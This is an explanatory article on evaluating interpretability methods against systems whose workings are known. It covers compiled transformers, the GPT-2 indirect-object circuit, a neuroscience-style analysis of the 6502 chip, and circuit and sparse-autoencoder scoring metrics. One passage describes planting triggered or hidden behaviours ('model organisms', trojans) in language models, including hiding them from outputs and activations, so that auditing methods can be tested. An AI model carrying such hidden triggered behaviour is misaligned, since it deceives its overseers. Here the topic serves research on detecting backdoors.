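# Testing interpretability methods on systems whose inner workings are known

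## Why interpretability methods need systems with known answers

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks represent internally and how they arrive at their outputs. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic, controlled by numbers called weights that are set by an automatic training process. Engineers design that process, but *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that people specify how models learn, not what they learn. Usually nobody knows what procedure the finished network follows.

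Interpretability methods are meant to fill that gap. Some score how much each part of an input mattered to an output. Others, known as mechanistic interpretability, are meant to reconstruct the computation inside the network. All of them produce claims about the network that need to be checked. One way to test a method is to run it on a system whose workings are already known. Those known workings are called the ground truth, and the system is called a testbed.

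### A circuit that nothing can confirm

GPT-2 small is a language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each; an attention head is a unit that moves information from one word position to another. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how this model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Their explanation identifies 26 heads and assigns each a role. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Others use that signal to steer the last group of heads away from "John", and the last group copies the remaining name to the output.

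Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit is plausible and reads like a small program. They tested it by checking whether the circuit alone performs the task as well as the whole model (faithfulness), whether it includes every part the model uses for the task (completeness), and whether it leaves out parts the task does not need (minimality). They report that the circuit fails the hardest of these tests. They also found backup heads, which copy the name only after an experimenter has disabled the heads that normally do so, so testing can change the mechanism being tested. All three checks involve disabling parts of GPT-2 and measuring the effect on its output. Wang and colleagues could not compare the circuit with an independent record of GPT-2's procedure, because no such record exists.

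Later researchers still needed a reference, and they used this circuit. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, scored automatic search methods partly by how well they recovered "canonical" circuits from earlier work, and called their metrics imperfect. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) listed the 26 heads simply as the "ground-truth" circuit. *IBCircuit* (2026) still begins its evaluation by testing whether its method reproduces circuits from previous work. If a new method's result differs from such a reference, either may be wrong. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the automatic searches repeat much the same interventions that the human researchers made and may miss the same things.

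Several explanations may also pass the same behavioural checks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation, and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue in *INTERPBENCH* that trusting a procedure for checking circuits requires testing whether it can tell true circuits from false ones, which in turn requires some known true circuits. These are rarely available for models trained on natural data. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that finding the mechanism of such a model is arguably the whole purpose of interpretability methods.

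### The basic concepts, on one sentence

The sentence about Mary and John is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

As GPT-2 processes the sentence, it computes a list of several hundred numbers, called activations, at every word position after every layer. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the word "dog", from which a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". In the Mary and John sentence, a useful feature would be "this name has occurred before". Researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern of numbers that the network adds to its activations in proportion to the feature's strength.

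According to the superposition hypothesis, a network that needs more features than it has numbers to store them in lets their directions overlap. For example, a plane has two dimensions, so only two directions in it can be perpendicular, but three features can share it if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and a reading along either of the other two gives cos 120°, which is −0.5. The network recovers the right answer if it treats negative readings as zero. If two features are present at once, both at strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true strength. The arrangement therefore works as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are present at the same time. Overlap also makes the network harder to interpret, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated features, and nobody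 can read the features off the individual numbers.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to undo the overlap. Researchers train it to rewrite each list of activations x as a sum, x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where the d's are learned directions, called latents, and nearly all of the coefficients a are zero for any given input. There can be far more latents than numbers in x. Researchers hope that one of them will correspond to "this name has occurred before". But training only rewards an accurate sum with few terms, and a set of directions can achieve that without being the set that the network uses.

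To build a probe, a researcher first picks a property, such as whether the repeated name in a sentence was the first or second name to appear. The researcher then labels many sentences with this property and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the network's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

Whether a model uses a component is a causal question, so testing it requires intervening on the model. Researchers can represent the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges carry information between them. A circuit is the part of this graph that carries out a given computation. To test whether a head belongs to the circuit, a researcher can ablate it by replacing its activation with zero or an average. Wang and colleagues averaged activations over sentences with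 the same template but three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar and removes the information about which name is repeated.

An interchange intervention replaces an activation with its value on a different input. For example, the base input could be the original sentence, and the source input could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "John". The model runs on the base input, except that one head is given its activation from the source input. If that head carries the repeated-name signal, the output should move from "Mary" to "John". The technique can only detect what differs between the two inputs. Both sentences call for a name, so the swap cannot identify the heads that make the model produce a name at all. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the same observation about prompts on the capitals of France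 and Italy, where the swap identifies the components that make the model answer "Paris" rather than "Rome", but not those that make it answer with a city.

Attribution methods stay with the input and score how much each part of it contributed to the output. A common recipe, which Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) set out in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, subtracts the output on an altered input from the output on the original:

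score of part j = f(input) − f(input with part j altered)

Here f could be the margin by which the model prefers "Mary" to "John", and the alteration could replace the second "John" with an unrelated name. For an image, the scores form a saliency map. However, the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, and some of the change in output may occur only because the input is unfamiliar to the model.

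### What "ground truth" can mean

The phrase covers several kinds of knowledge, and they license different conclusions.

The most complete known answers come from systems that somebody designed. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, for example, tried out the methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor. Among neural networks, the main example is the compiled transformer (the transformer is the architecture of GPT-2 and most language models since). A tool called Tracr converts a short program in the RASP language into transformer weights that execute it, so the mapping from weights to functional roles is known from the start, as Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) explain in *TracrBench*. If somebody compiled a program for the repeated-name rule, the statement "this head detects duplicates" would be clearly right or wrong. Such a system can show whether a method recovers the actual algorithm, which parts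 it misses, and whether it reports any that don't exist. But the program describes the system at only one level, and a correct description at another level may look different. Barez and colleagues list as an open question whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth at all.

Researchers can also give components known causal roles through training instead of writing the weights by hand. In interchange intervention training, they first draw the desired circuit and assign each of its variables to a component of an untrained network. During training, they perform the same interchange intervention on the circuit and the network, and penalise the network whenever the two outputs differ. Gupta and colleagues add a penalty for any influence from components outside the circuit. The tester then knows which components carry which variable and can check whether a method finds them,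 but doesn't know how each component computes its variable. These roles are also guaranteed only on inputs like those used in training. On other inputs, components outside the circuit may affect the output.

Sometimes researchers know how the data was made. They can construct activation vectors by adding chosen directions in chosen amounts, with no network involved, and test whether an SAE recovers those directions. The correct answer is exact in this case, but less certain when a network trains on synthetic data, because what the network relies on may differ from what generated the labels. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues stress this distinction and argue that an explanation should describe what the model does, even if the model has learned an accidental correlation. *XAI-Units* (2025) cites the Rashomon effect, the fact that quite different models can fit the same data, and concludes that attributions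 derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only if the model is handcrafted too. In *Transparency at the Source* (2023), researchers generated text from an explicit grammar and trained language models on it. They knew the true source of every sentence but still needed interpretability tools to find out how the models processed it.

Careful dataset design can narrow the gap. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), on attribution for images, places six kinds of geometric shape on busy picture-book backgrounds taken from the same pool for all six. The background then carries no information about the class, so it is reasonable to assume that a successful classifier relies on the shape. That assumption is not justified for photographs of birds, because a model may recognise a bird by its surroundings. Outlines drawn by human annotators do not solve this problem. According to *Unifying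 VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, comparing explanations with human judgement measures their plausibility, whereas a synthetic dataset that encodes exactly one rationale can test their fidelity to the model.

In other testbeds, the tester knows the state of the task but not how the network encodes it. For a network trained on a board game, a computer can work out the position after every move. For GPT-2 and the Mary sentence, anyone can see which name is repeated. The tester can then check whether a method finds the variable in the activations and, with interventions, whether the model uses it. Success is informative, but failure is hard to interpret because the method may have missed the variable or the network may never have represented it in the form the tester expected.

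A planted behaviour provides the least detailed kind of ground truth. A developer trains a model to misbehave when a trigger appears, or to follow a hidden rule, and gives it to investigators who do not know what was planted. Many authors call these models "model organisms", though *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the term for any much-studied network, including GPT-2. The test measures whether a method helps people discover the behaviour, and whether it helps more than questioning the model does. It cannot confirm an explanation of the mechanism, because the developer does not know the mechanism either.

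| Testbed | What the tester knows | What a test can settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor | The complete design | Whether an analysis of recordings leads back to the design | Whether the lesson applies to trained networks |
| Transformer compiled from a program | The algorithm and the component behind each step | Which components and connections a method finds, misses or invents | Whether the method copes with superposition and trained weights |
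| Network trained to follow a circuit | Which component carries which variable | Whether a method locates those components | How each component works inside |
| Synthetic activations | The feature directions and their amounts | Whether an SAE recovers them | Whether real activations have this structure |
| Dataset with a planted signal | Which part of the input determines the label | Whether an attribution method points to that part | Whether the network relies on it, unless the design rules out alternatives |
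| Network trained on a game or algorithmic task | The true state at every step | Whether a method finds the state in the activations | The form of the encoding and the algorithm |
| Pretrained language model with labelled prompts | The value of a task variable in each prompt | Whether a method isolates that variable | The circuit that computes it |
| Model with a planted trojan or hidden rule | The behaviour and what sets it off | Whether investigators discover it with the method's help | The mechanism |

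### The trade-off between knowledge and realism

Knowing more about a system's insides usually means working with something less like the models that people want to understand. Compiled transformers are the clearest case. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of their weights and activations are zero, that none of their features are in superposition, and that the task occupies only a small part of the activations. Methods rest on assumptions about trained networks, so these differences can distort a test in either direction. An SAE exists to separate overlapping features. In a network where nothing overlaps, a good score says little about that ability, and a poor one may only mean that the method met conditions it was never built for. (Whether a failure on an easy system should still count against a method is a separate dispute.)

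Several designs give up some knowledge of the system to make it more realistic. Gupta and colleagues fix only the assignment of roles and leave the weights to be learned in training. *Transparency at the Source* takes its grammar from a large body of natural text, so the generated sentences approach the richness of real language while their exact probabilities remain available. Neither step guarantees that findings will generalize, and *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) cautions that results on a partly transparent toy model may not hold for large opaque ones. A system can also be realistic in some ways but not others. For example, a network trained on a board game learns its weights in the ordinary way, but it is small and has never processed English.

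Planted behaviours look like the way out, since the developer can start from a full-sized language model. But the planting itself changes the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, note that tests of this kind assume the altered model to be representative of models in actual use, and they ask developers to check the assumption. The behaviour should appear reliably when triggered, general ability should survive, and neither the model's text nor its activations should give the secret away. Their own recipe turns the trade-off into a dial. After planting the behaviour, they average the weights of the altered model with those of the original:

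W = (1 − q) · W(original) + q · W(altered), with q between 0 and 1

At q = 1 the model has the planted behaviour at full strength, along with any damage from the training, and at q = 0 it is the original model, without the behaviour. Lowering q brings the model closer to an ordinary one but also makes the behaviour less reliable, and the behaviour is the only thing the tester knows for certain about the model.

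## Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

Neuroscientists have many ways to analyse brain recordings but, like interpretability researchers, they can't check their results against an independent account of how the system works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried common neuroscience analyses on a computer chip that engineers understand completely. The results were orderly and often looked like those from real brains, but Jonas and Kording judged that the analyses fell well short of explaining the chip.

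### A radio and an alien computer

The idea goes back to a critique of molecular biology, Lazebnik's *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), which imagined biologists studying a radio with their usual methods. In Jonas and Kording's retelling, the biologists would collect many identical radios, fire metal pellets at them at close range and record which broken part goes with which fault. Lazebnik held that people understand a system when they can fix it.

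He blamed the biologists' failure partly on their language. Biologists draw boxes and arrows, which are hard to turn into quantitative predictions. An engineer's diagram of a radio gives the value of every capacitor but leaves out its colour, so another engineer can calculate what the circuit will do. Schilling, Sedley and colleagues (2022) review his argument in *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* and apply it to research on tinnitus.

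Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, moved the thought experiment to a computer. His neuropsychologist gathers a hundred machines damaged by a hammer, picks out the few with a faulty display and finds that they all have a damaged video card. She rightly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she still doesn't know how it produces a picture.

### The chip and the standard of understanding

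Jonas and Kording carried out such an experiment on the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor. The 6502 and the nearly identical 6507 ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari Video Game System. An earlier project, Visual6502, had removed the packaging from several chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out the wiring from the images. The chip has 3,510 transistors that act as electrically controlled switches. A simulator built from this wiring gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

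Jonas and Kording used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". They simulated ten seconds of each, or more than 250 frames, with nobody playing.

Jonas and Kording also said in advance what a good answer would look like. A processor repeats a cycle in which it reads an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that switch parts of the chip on or off, and carries it out. For example, it may send the contents of two registers (stores of one byte each) to the arithmetic logic unit, which adds them. That unit contains a byte-wide adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Computer science undergraduates learn this hierarchy, and Jonas and Kording asked whether each analysis led towards it.

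A perfect simulation does not meet this standard, although it reproduces everything the chip does. Gurushankar and Grover (2021) turned Lazebnik's repair test into a formal definition in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*. Under their definition, anyone who claims to have reverse-engineered a circuit must be able to use a short description of it to name a minimal set of changes that would give it a desired new behaviour. The limit on length rules out storing the whole simulation as the description. Gurushankar and Grover proved that no general procedure can meet this requirement for every system, but they also worked through small circuits for which it can be met.

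Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can also reproduce every output of a neural network exactly without understanding the network.

### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

In a lesion study, a researcher disables part of a system and sees which ability fails. Ablation applies the same logic to neural networks. Jonas and Kording damaged each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on, and checked whether the chip still got far enough to draw the first frame of each game. They counted 1,565 transistors whose damage had no effect and 1,560 whose damage stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

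Someone who did not know the chip might label the last group "Donkey Kong transistors", "Space Invaders transistors" and "Pitfall transistors". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The rules of *Donkey Kong* are in the game's code, which is stored in memory separate from the processor. The processor executes that code one instruction at a time, as it would any other program. The transistors implement simple functions, such as adding two bits, that every program can use.

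A hypothetical fault shows how such a general part can look specific to one game. Suppose one stuck transistor makes the adder always carry a 1 from the lower four bits of a number to the upper four, even when the lower bits add up to less than 16. Then 9 + 8 still gives 17, because that sum needs the carry, but 5 + 6 gives 27 instead of 11. Suppose *Donkey Kong* uses one of the wrong sums to find its next instruction and crashes before the first frame, while the other two games use wrong sums only to choose a colour. Those two still draw a frame, though in the wrong colour, so they count as unharmed. The transistor then appears in the *Donkey Kong* group, although it does the same job in all three games. A different set of games, or a stricter test of failure, would put it in another group.

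So a sound experiment can still lead to a wrong conclusion. The transistor is necessary for *Donkey Kong* under these conditions, but that does not reveal its function. A lack of effect is also hard to interpret, because the 1,565 apparently dispensable transistors may matter later in the game or in programs that nobody ran. Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, because each failure would then have pointed to one function.

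### Orderly results from the other analyses

In the region around three registers, an algorithm that groups transistors by their wiring separated those that hold a state from those that mostly invert a signal. It also found a group that controls the registers. In a brain, such groups would look like cell types, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The groups reflect a mixture of local and global wiring.

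To analyze the chip's activity, Jonas and Kording treated each switch of a transistor from off to on as a "spike", the electrical pulse of a neuron. They then drew tuning curves, which neuroscientists use to show how a cell's spike rate depends on some property of the world. Here, that property was the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel in *Space Invaders*. The spike rates of a few transistors varied strongly with brightness, some with a single clear peak. But none of the five transistors whose curves the paper shows directly helps set a pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that the curves reflect different stages of the game. If a transistor is more active during a stage when the screen is also brighter, its activity will correlate with brightness even though neither controls the other.

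Correlations between transistors were just as hard to interpret. In a sample of 64, most pairs showed little or no correlation, but a model that assumed the transistors were independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong collective correlation in neurons, and often assume that it offers insight into how neurons interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions.

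Next, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching over whole regions of the chip, to imitate electrodes and brain scanners that pick up many cells at once. Each region had its own rhythms, and the power at different frequencies roughly followed a power law. Neuroscientists often take this pattern as a sign of self-organised criticality, a state balanced between order and disorder. On the chip, the rhythms are a by-product of repetitive computation and are little help in working out where information goes.

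Granger causality is meant to show whether one signal affects another. A signal X "Granger-causes" a signal Y if the past of X improves a prediction of Y beyond what Y's own past allows. Jonas and Kording applied this test to the averaged activity of five regions: two parts of the instruction decoder, the status bits, the registers and the accumulator (the register that collects results). The test correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator. But in *Donkey Kong* it wrongly linked the two parts of the decoder, which work independently, and in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. These errors can be identified because the chip's design is known, whereas in a brain the right and wrong links would look equally credible.

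The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors at once. Non-negative matrix factorization rewrites their activity at each time t as a sum of a few fixed patterns w with changing strengths h, none of them negative:

activity(t) ≈ h₁(t)w₁ + h₂(t)w₂ + … + h₆(t)w₆

Jonas and Kording compared the strengths of the six patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The method therefore recovered real and important signals. But a clock only sets the pace, so finding it doesn't explain how the chip decodes an instruction or adds two numbers. The researchers also had help that a neuroscientist would lack. They could label the patterns because they had a list of the chip's true signals, and they chose six patterns by hand because that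 number gave the most interpretable results.

### Do the failures depend on the chip?

Jonas and Kording acknowledge the objection that a brain is not a processor. Neurons work in parallel on a huge scale, each has far more inputs than a transistor, and brains evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has one kind of transistor, no randomness and few modules, and an experimenter can reach every part of it.

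That reply does not cover redundancy. Damage to any one of 1,560 transistors, 44 per cent of the total, stopped every game, which means that much of the chip has no backup. Brain regions can take over from damaged ones, and GPT-2 has backup heads that act only when others fail. Lesions in such systems can therefore mislead in the opposite direction, by showing no effect when the damaged part normally performs the function being tested.

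The standard of success may also apply only to engineered systems. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises the possibility that the brain, unlike the chip, has no hierarchy of modules to find. If so, a method's failure to recover the chip's hierarchy would matter less for neuroscience. But identifying a transistor as specific to Donkey Kong and missing the link between the accumulator and the registers would still be mistakes, and their likely causes, such as a narrow choice of tasks, can arise in any complex system.

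Other critics object to the games. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) argue that ten seconds of a game running without a player is a fragment of activity rather than behaviour. In their view, even a complete recording of a real game and better algorithms would not have helped, because Jonas and Kording had no hypothesis about the task from which to work out which patterns mattered. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the play, including the movement on the screen, the scores and the responses to the joystick, and then ask how the chip produces it.

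This criticism is fair. Jonas and Kording concede that their behaviours were passive, since the simulator ran too slowly for anyone to play. But the proposed remedy may not reveal the chip's design, because studying play would mostly uncover the rules of the game, which belong to the program and not to the processor running it. Tasks that isolate an operation of the processor, such as the repeated arithmetic that Jonas and Kording suggest, would help more.

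Better experiments might well have succeeded, and Jonas and Kording do not claim otherwise. They describe their use of the methods as naive. They recommend controlling the exact code that the chip runs, starting from theories of what to look for (such as an adder), and developing analyses that search explicitly for hierarchy or combine data from several processors. They also propose keeping the chip as a testbed for new methods. Their results are therefore evidence against applying standard analyses to whatever data is available, but much weaker evidence against testing a specific hypothesis.

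### Testing the same tools on artificial networks

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes using artificial neural networks as the test system because they are more like the brain than a microprocessor is. Both brains and artificial networks have many simple units that work in parallel, but experimenters can observe and alter every unit in an artificial network. Some tools don't transfer, such as those for analyzing rhythms or averaged electrical signals, which have no natural counterpart in most artificial networks.

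Lindsay sees an advantage in testing methods on ordinary trained networks, whose algorithms nobody knows. Researchers who already know the answer may credit a method with a discovery that their own knowledge led them to. They may also design methods that find only the kinds of mechanism they expect. Lindsay would instead check a method's results by experiment. Suppose that a network classifies handwritten digits in noisy images, and that an analysis separates its activity into components for the digit and components for the noise. If the separation is real, removing the noise components should improve the classification. Lindsay would grade each method on a scale that runs from no interpretable result, to a vague intuition, to a claim specific enough to guide an experiment, to a claim that the experiment confirms. Researchers would choose the methods and networks in advance and report every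 outcome, including failures.

The problem with tuning curves in the microprocessor also appears in artificial networks. Lindsay cites several studies of how selectively single units respond to particular inputs. This selectivity mattered far less for a network's performance than its prominence in neuroscience would suggest, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance.

A confirmed prediction is still weaker evidence than a comparison with a known design, because it supports the tested claim but doesn't show what the method missed. Jonas and Kording could identify a missing arrow because they knew which arrows belonged there. Their experiment shows that an analysis can give clean, repeatable and partly correct results without revealing the mechanism. It cannot show how often this would happen in a trained network. Measuring that requires trained networks with known circuits,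 which Gupta and colleagues built for InterpBench.

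## Scoring a recovered circuit or feature against the known one

The circuit a method recovers seldom matches the known circuit exactly, so testers need a way to score partly correct answers. Several measures are in common use, and the same answer can score well on one and poorly on another.

### Counting edges

A small graph might have an input I, three attention heads A, B and C, and an output O. If every node has an edge to every later node, there are ten edges. The known circuit might consist of I→A, I→B, A→B and B→O, with head C playing no part.

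A circuit discovery method usually gives each edge an importance score and reports all edges above a threshold. At any threshold, the tester can compute two rates:

true positive rate = circuit edges reported ÷ all circuit edges

false positive rate = other edges reported ÷ all other edges

Suppose a method ranks the ten edges as follows. Each row gives the rates if the threshold falls just below that edge.

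| Rank | Edge | In the circuit? | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I→A | yes | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | B→O | yes | 2/4 | 0 |
| 3 | A→O | no | 2/4 | 1/6 |
| 4 | A→B | yes | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| 5 | I→C | no | 3/4 | 2/6 |
| 6 | I→B | yes | 4/4 | 2/6 |
| 7–10 | B→C, A→C, C→O, I→O | no | 4/4 | 3/6 to 6/6 |

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The area under it is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. If each circuit edge is paired with each non-circuit edge, the area equals the share of pairs in which the circuit edge ranks higher. Here, four circuit edges and six non-circuit edges make 24 pairs. I→A and B→O each outrank all six non-circuit edges, A→B outranks five, and I→B outranks four, so the area is 21/24, or 0.875. Gupta and colleagues use this area to compare circuit discovery methods on InterpBench.

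A method can score a large area and still recover a poor circuit. In a graph with 10 circuit edges and 1,000 others, a method could rank 50 wrong edges above all the right ones and still have an area of 0.95. Lowering the threshold enough to include the whole circuit would then return 60 edges, 50 of them wrong. The area also averages over all thresholds, whereas someone studying an ordinary model has to pick one without knowing the true circuit. Finally, the area counts all edges equally. In the small graph, missing B→O is penalized no more than missing I→B, although B→O is the circuit's only route to the output.

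### Replacing activations

Other scores test what the components do. The most common is faithfulness, which compares the full model M with a version F in which everything outside the proposed circuit is ablated. For the sentence about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues used the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities:

faithfulness = 100 × [F(Mary) − F(John)] ÷ [M(Mary) − M(John)]

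A faithfulness score of 100 per cent means that the circuit's output favours "Mary" by the same margin as the full model's. Researchers can measure faithfulness without knowing the true circuit, so they can use it on any model. But the score includes no penalty for superfluous parts, and the whole network trivially scores 100 per cent.

When the circuit is known, the tester can check individual variables. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the network and the known circuit give the same output after the same swap in both. A high IIA shows that the assigned components carry their variables, but other components may also be influencing the output. Gupta and colleagues show this with a network that computes 3x + 2. Such a network could, for example, add up three components, a = 3x + 2, b = x and c = −x, while the circuit includes only a. On the base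 input x = 1, the output is 5. Swapping in a from the source input x = 4 changes the output to 14 in both the network and the circuit. The two match in this way for every input pair, so IIA is perfect. But swapping in b from the same source changes the network's output from 5 to 8, although b should have no effect according to the circuit.

The strict version of interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) tests whether components outside the circuit affect the output. It is the share of input pairs for which the output stays the same when such a component's activation on one input is replaced with its activation on the other.

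Node effect applies the same idea to one component V at a time:

effect of V = share of input pairs for which the output, after swapping V, differs from the correct answer for the base input

It should be high inside the circuit and near zero outside. However, a circuit component can show no effect on a given pair simply because its variable has the same value in both inputs. Node effect also ignores any change too small to alter the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a graded measure based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If D is the divergence between a run's output and the correct answer for the base input, then

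normalised KL divergence = [D(swapped run) − D(base run)] ÷ [D(source run) − D(base run)]

The result is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if it does as much damage as replacing the entire input. Suppose the model gives the base input's correct answer a probability of 0.9 normally, 0.6 after the swap and 0.1 on the source input. After the swap, the most probable answer is still the same, so the node effect is 0, but the normalised divergence is 0.18. The measure becomes unstable when both inputs have nearly the same correct answer, because the denominator is then close to zero.

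IIA also depends on how freely the tester may choose where a variable is stored. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently complex mapping between algorithm and activations can always align the two perfectly. In its experiments, non-linear mappings reached an IIA of more than 80 per cent on untrained networks with random weights. A key that fixes each variable's location removes this freedom, unless the method being tested searches for the location itself.

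### How the choice of ablation changes the result

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in designing an ablation experiment, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what replacement value to use, and which word positions to ablate. It compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made the same choices.

The method of ablation greatly affected the faithfulness score of the circuit from Wang and colleagues. The original test, which replaced nodes with their averages at specific word positions, gave a score of 87 per cent. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the typical score rose well above 100 per cent. Yet ablating edges fitted the original hypothesis best, because Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit as a set of edges. Scores were lower when the replacement activations came from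 individual other sentences rather than averages, and when ablation covered every word position rather than specific ones.

The order of averaging also changed the score. Suppose the full model's margin in favour of the right name is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's margins are 2 and 1.5. Averaging the margins before dividing gives 1.75/2.5, or 70 per cent. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 50 and 150, gives 100 per cent. Wang and colleagues had used the first method, which also gave the lower score on their data. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a good average did not mean that the circuit matched the model on every prompt.

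The correct answer key can also depend on how edges are ablated. Miller and colleagues examined a compiled transformer that outputs, at each position, the proportion of earlier characters that are an "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, contributes only information about position, which is the same for every text of a given length. The edge counts as part of the circuit if the test sets its activation to zero, which destroys the positional information, but not if the test replaces the activation with one from another text of the same length, which changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues had scored three search methods against the key for zero ablation, although the methods used or approximated replacement from other inputs, and all three appeared to fall short. When Miller and colleagues used the key for replacement and adapted two of the methods to work on edges, all three recovered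 the circuit perfectly.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a small single-author study, shows the same effect in a trained language model. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the model's margin for the right answer on capital-city questions by 27 per cent. Replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital-city questions had almost no effect, because the values hardly differed between questions. The neurons were necessary, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

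InterpBench has a similar ambiguity. In its networks, replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with their averages had no effect, but setting them to zero (zero ablation) did. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) respond to the general problem in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* by reporting six checks instead of one faithfulness score.

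### Scores for features

For sparse autoencoders, the ground truth is a list of true feature directions and a record of when each feature is present. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) scores a set of latents against this ground truth in several ways. The starting point is the absolute cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same or opposite and 0 if they are perpendicular.

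- Maximum cosine similarity is a latent's similarity to the closest true feature.
- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages over them.
- Uniqueness is the number of different features that are the closest match for some latent, divided by the number of latents.
- Precision and recall treat a latent as a detector of its closest feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

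Suppose the true directions are d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0) and d₃ = (0, 0, 1), and an SAE has learned w₁ = (1, 0, 0), w₂ = (0.96, 0.28, 0) and w₃ = (0, 0, 1). Both w₁ and w₂ match d₁ closely, and no latent is close to d₂. The latents' maximum similarities to any true direction are 1, 0.96 and 1. One-to-one matching pairs d₁ with w₁ only, which leaves w₂ paired with d₂, at a similarity of 0.28.

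An SAE uses separate weights to decide when a latent fires, so F1 depends on more than these directions. The two copies might both fire whenever feature 1 is present, or each might fire on a different half of its occurrences. Assume w₃ detects feature 3 perfectly in both cases.

| Score | Both copies always fire | Each copy fires half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the maximum cosine similarities | 0.99 | 0.99 |
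| MCC | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Uniqueness | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mean F1 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

In the first case, the SAE has a perfect F1 even though it missed a third of the features, because F1 averages over latents and no latent represents feature 2. In the second case, F1 falls while the direction scores stay the same.

MCC detects the duplicate, but it averages over only as many pairs as there are latents or features, whichever is fewer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents for a dataset with 16,384 features, so even a perfect MCC would leave three-quarters of the features without a latent. MCC also ignores sign, so a latent pointing in exactly the wrong direction counts as a match. Uniqueness measures only how widely the latents spread across the features, so latents that each match a different feature badly still score 1.

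F1 is a better measure than plain accuracy here. The rarest features in the dataset are present in about one of every 2,000 activation vectors, so a detector that never fires would be 99.95 per cent accurate on them. F1 is also better than an SAE's reconstruction error, which can improve while the recovery of features gets worse.

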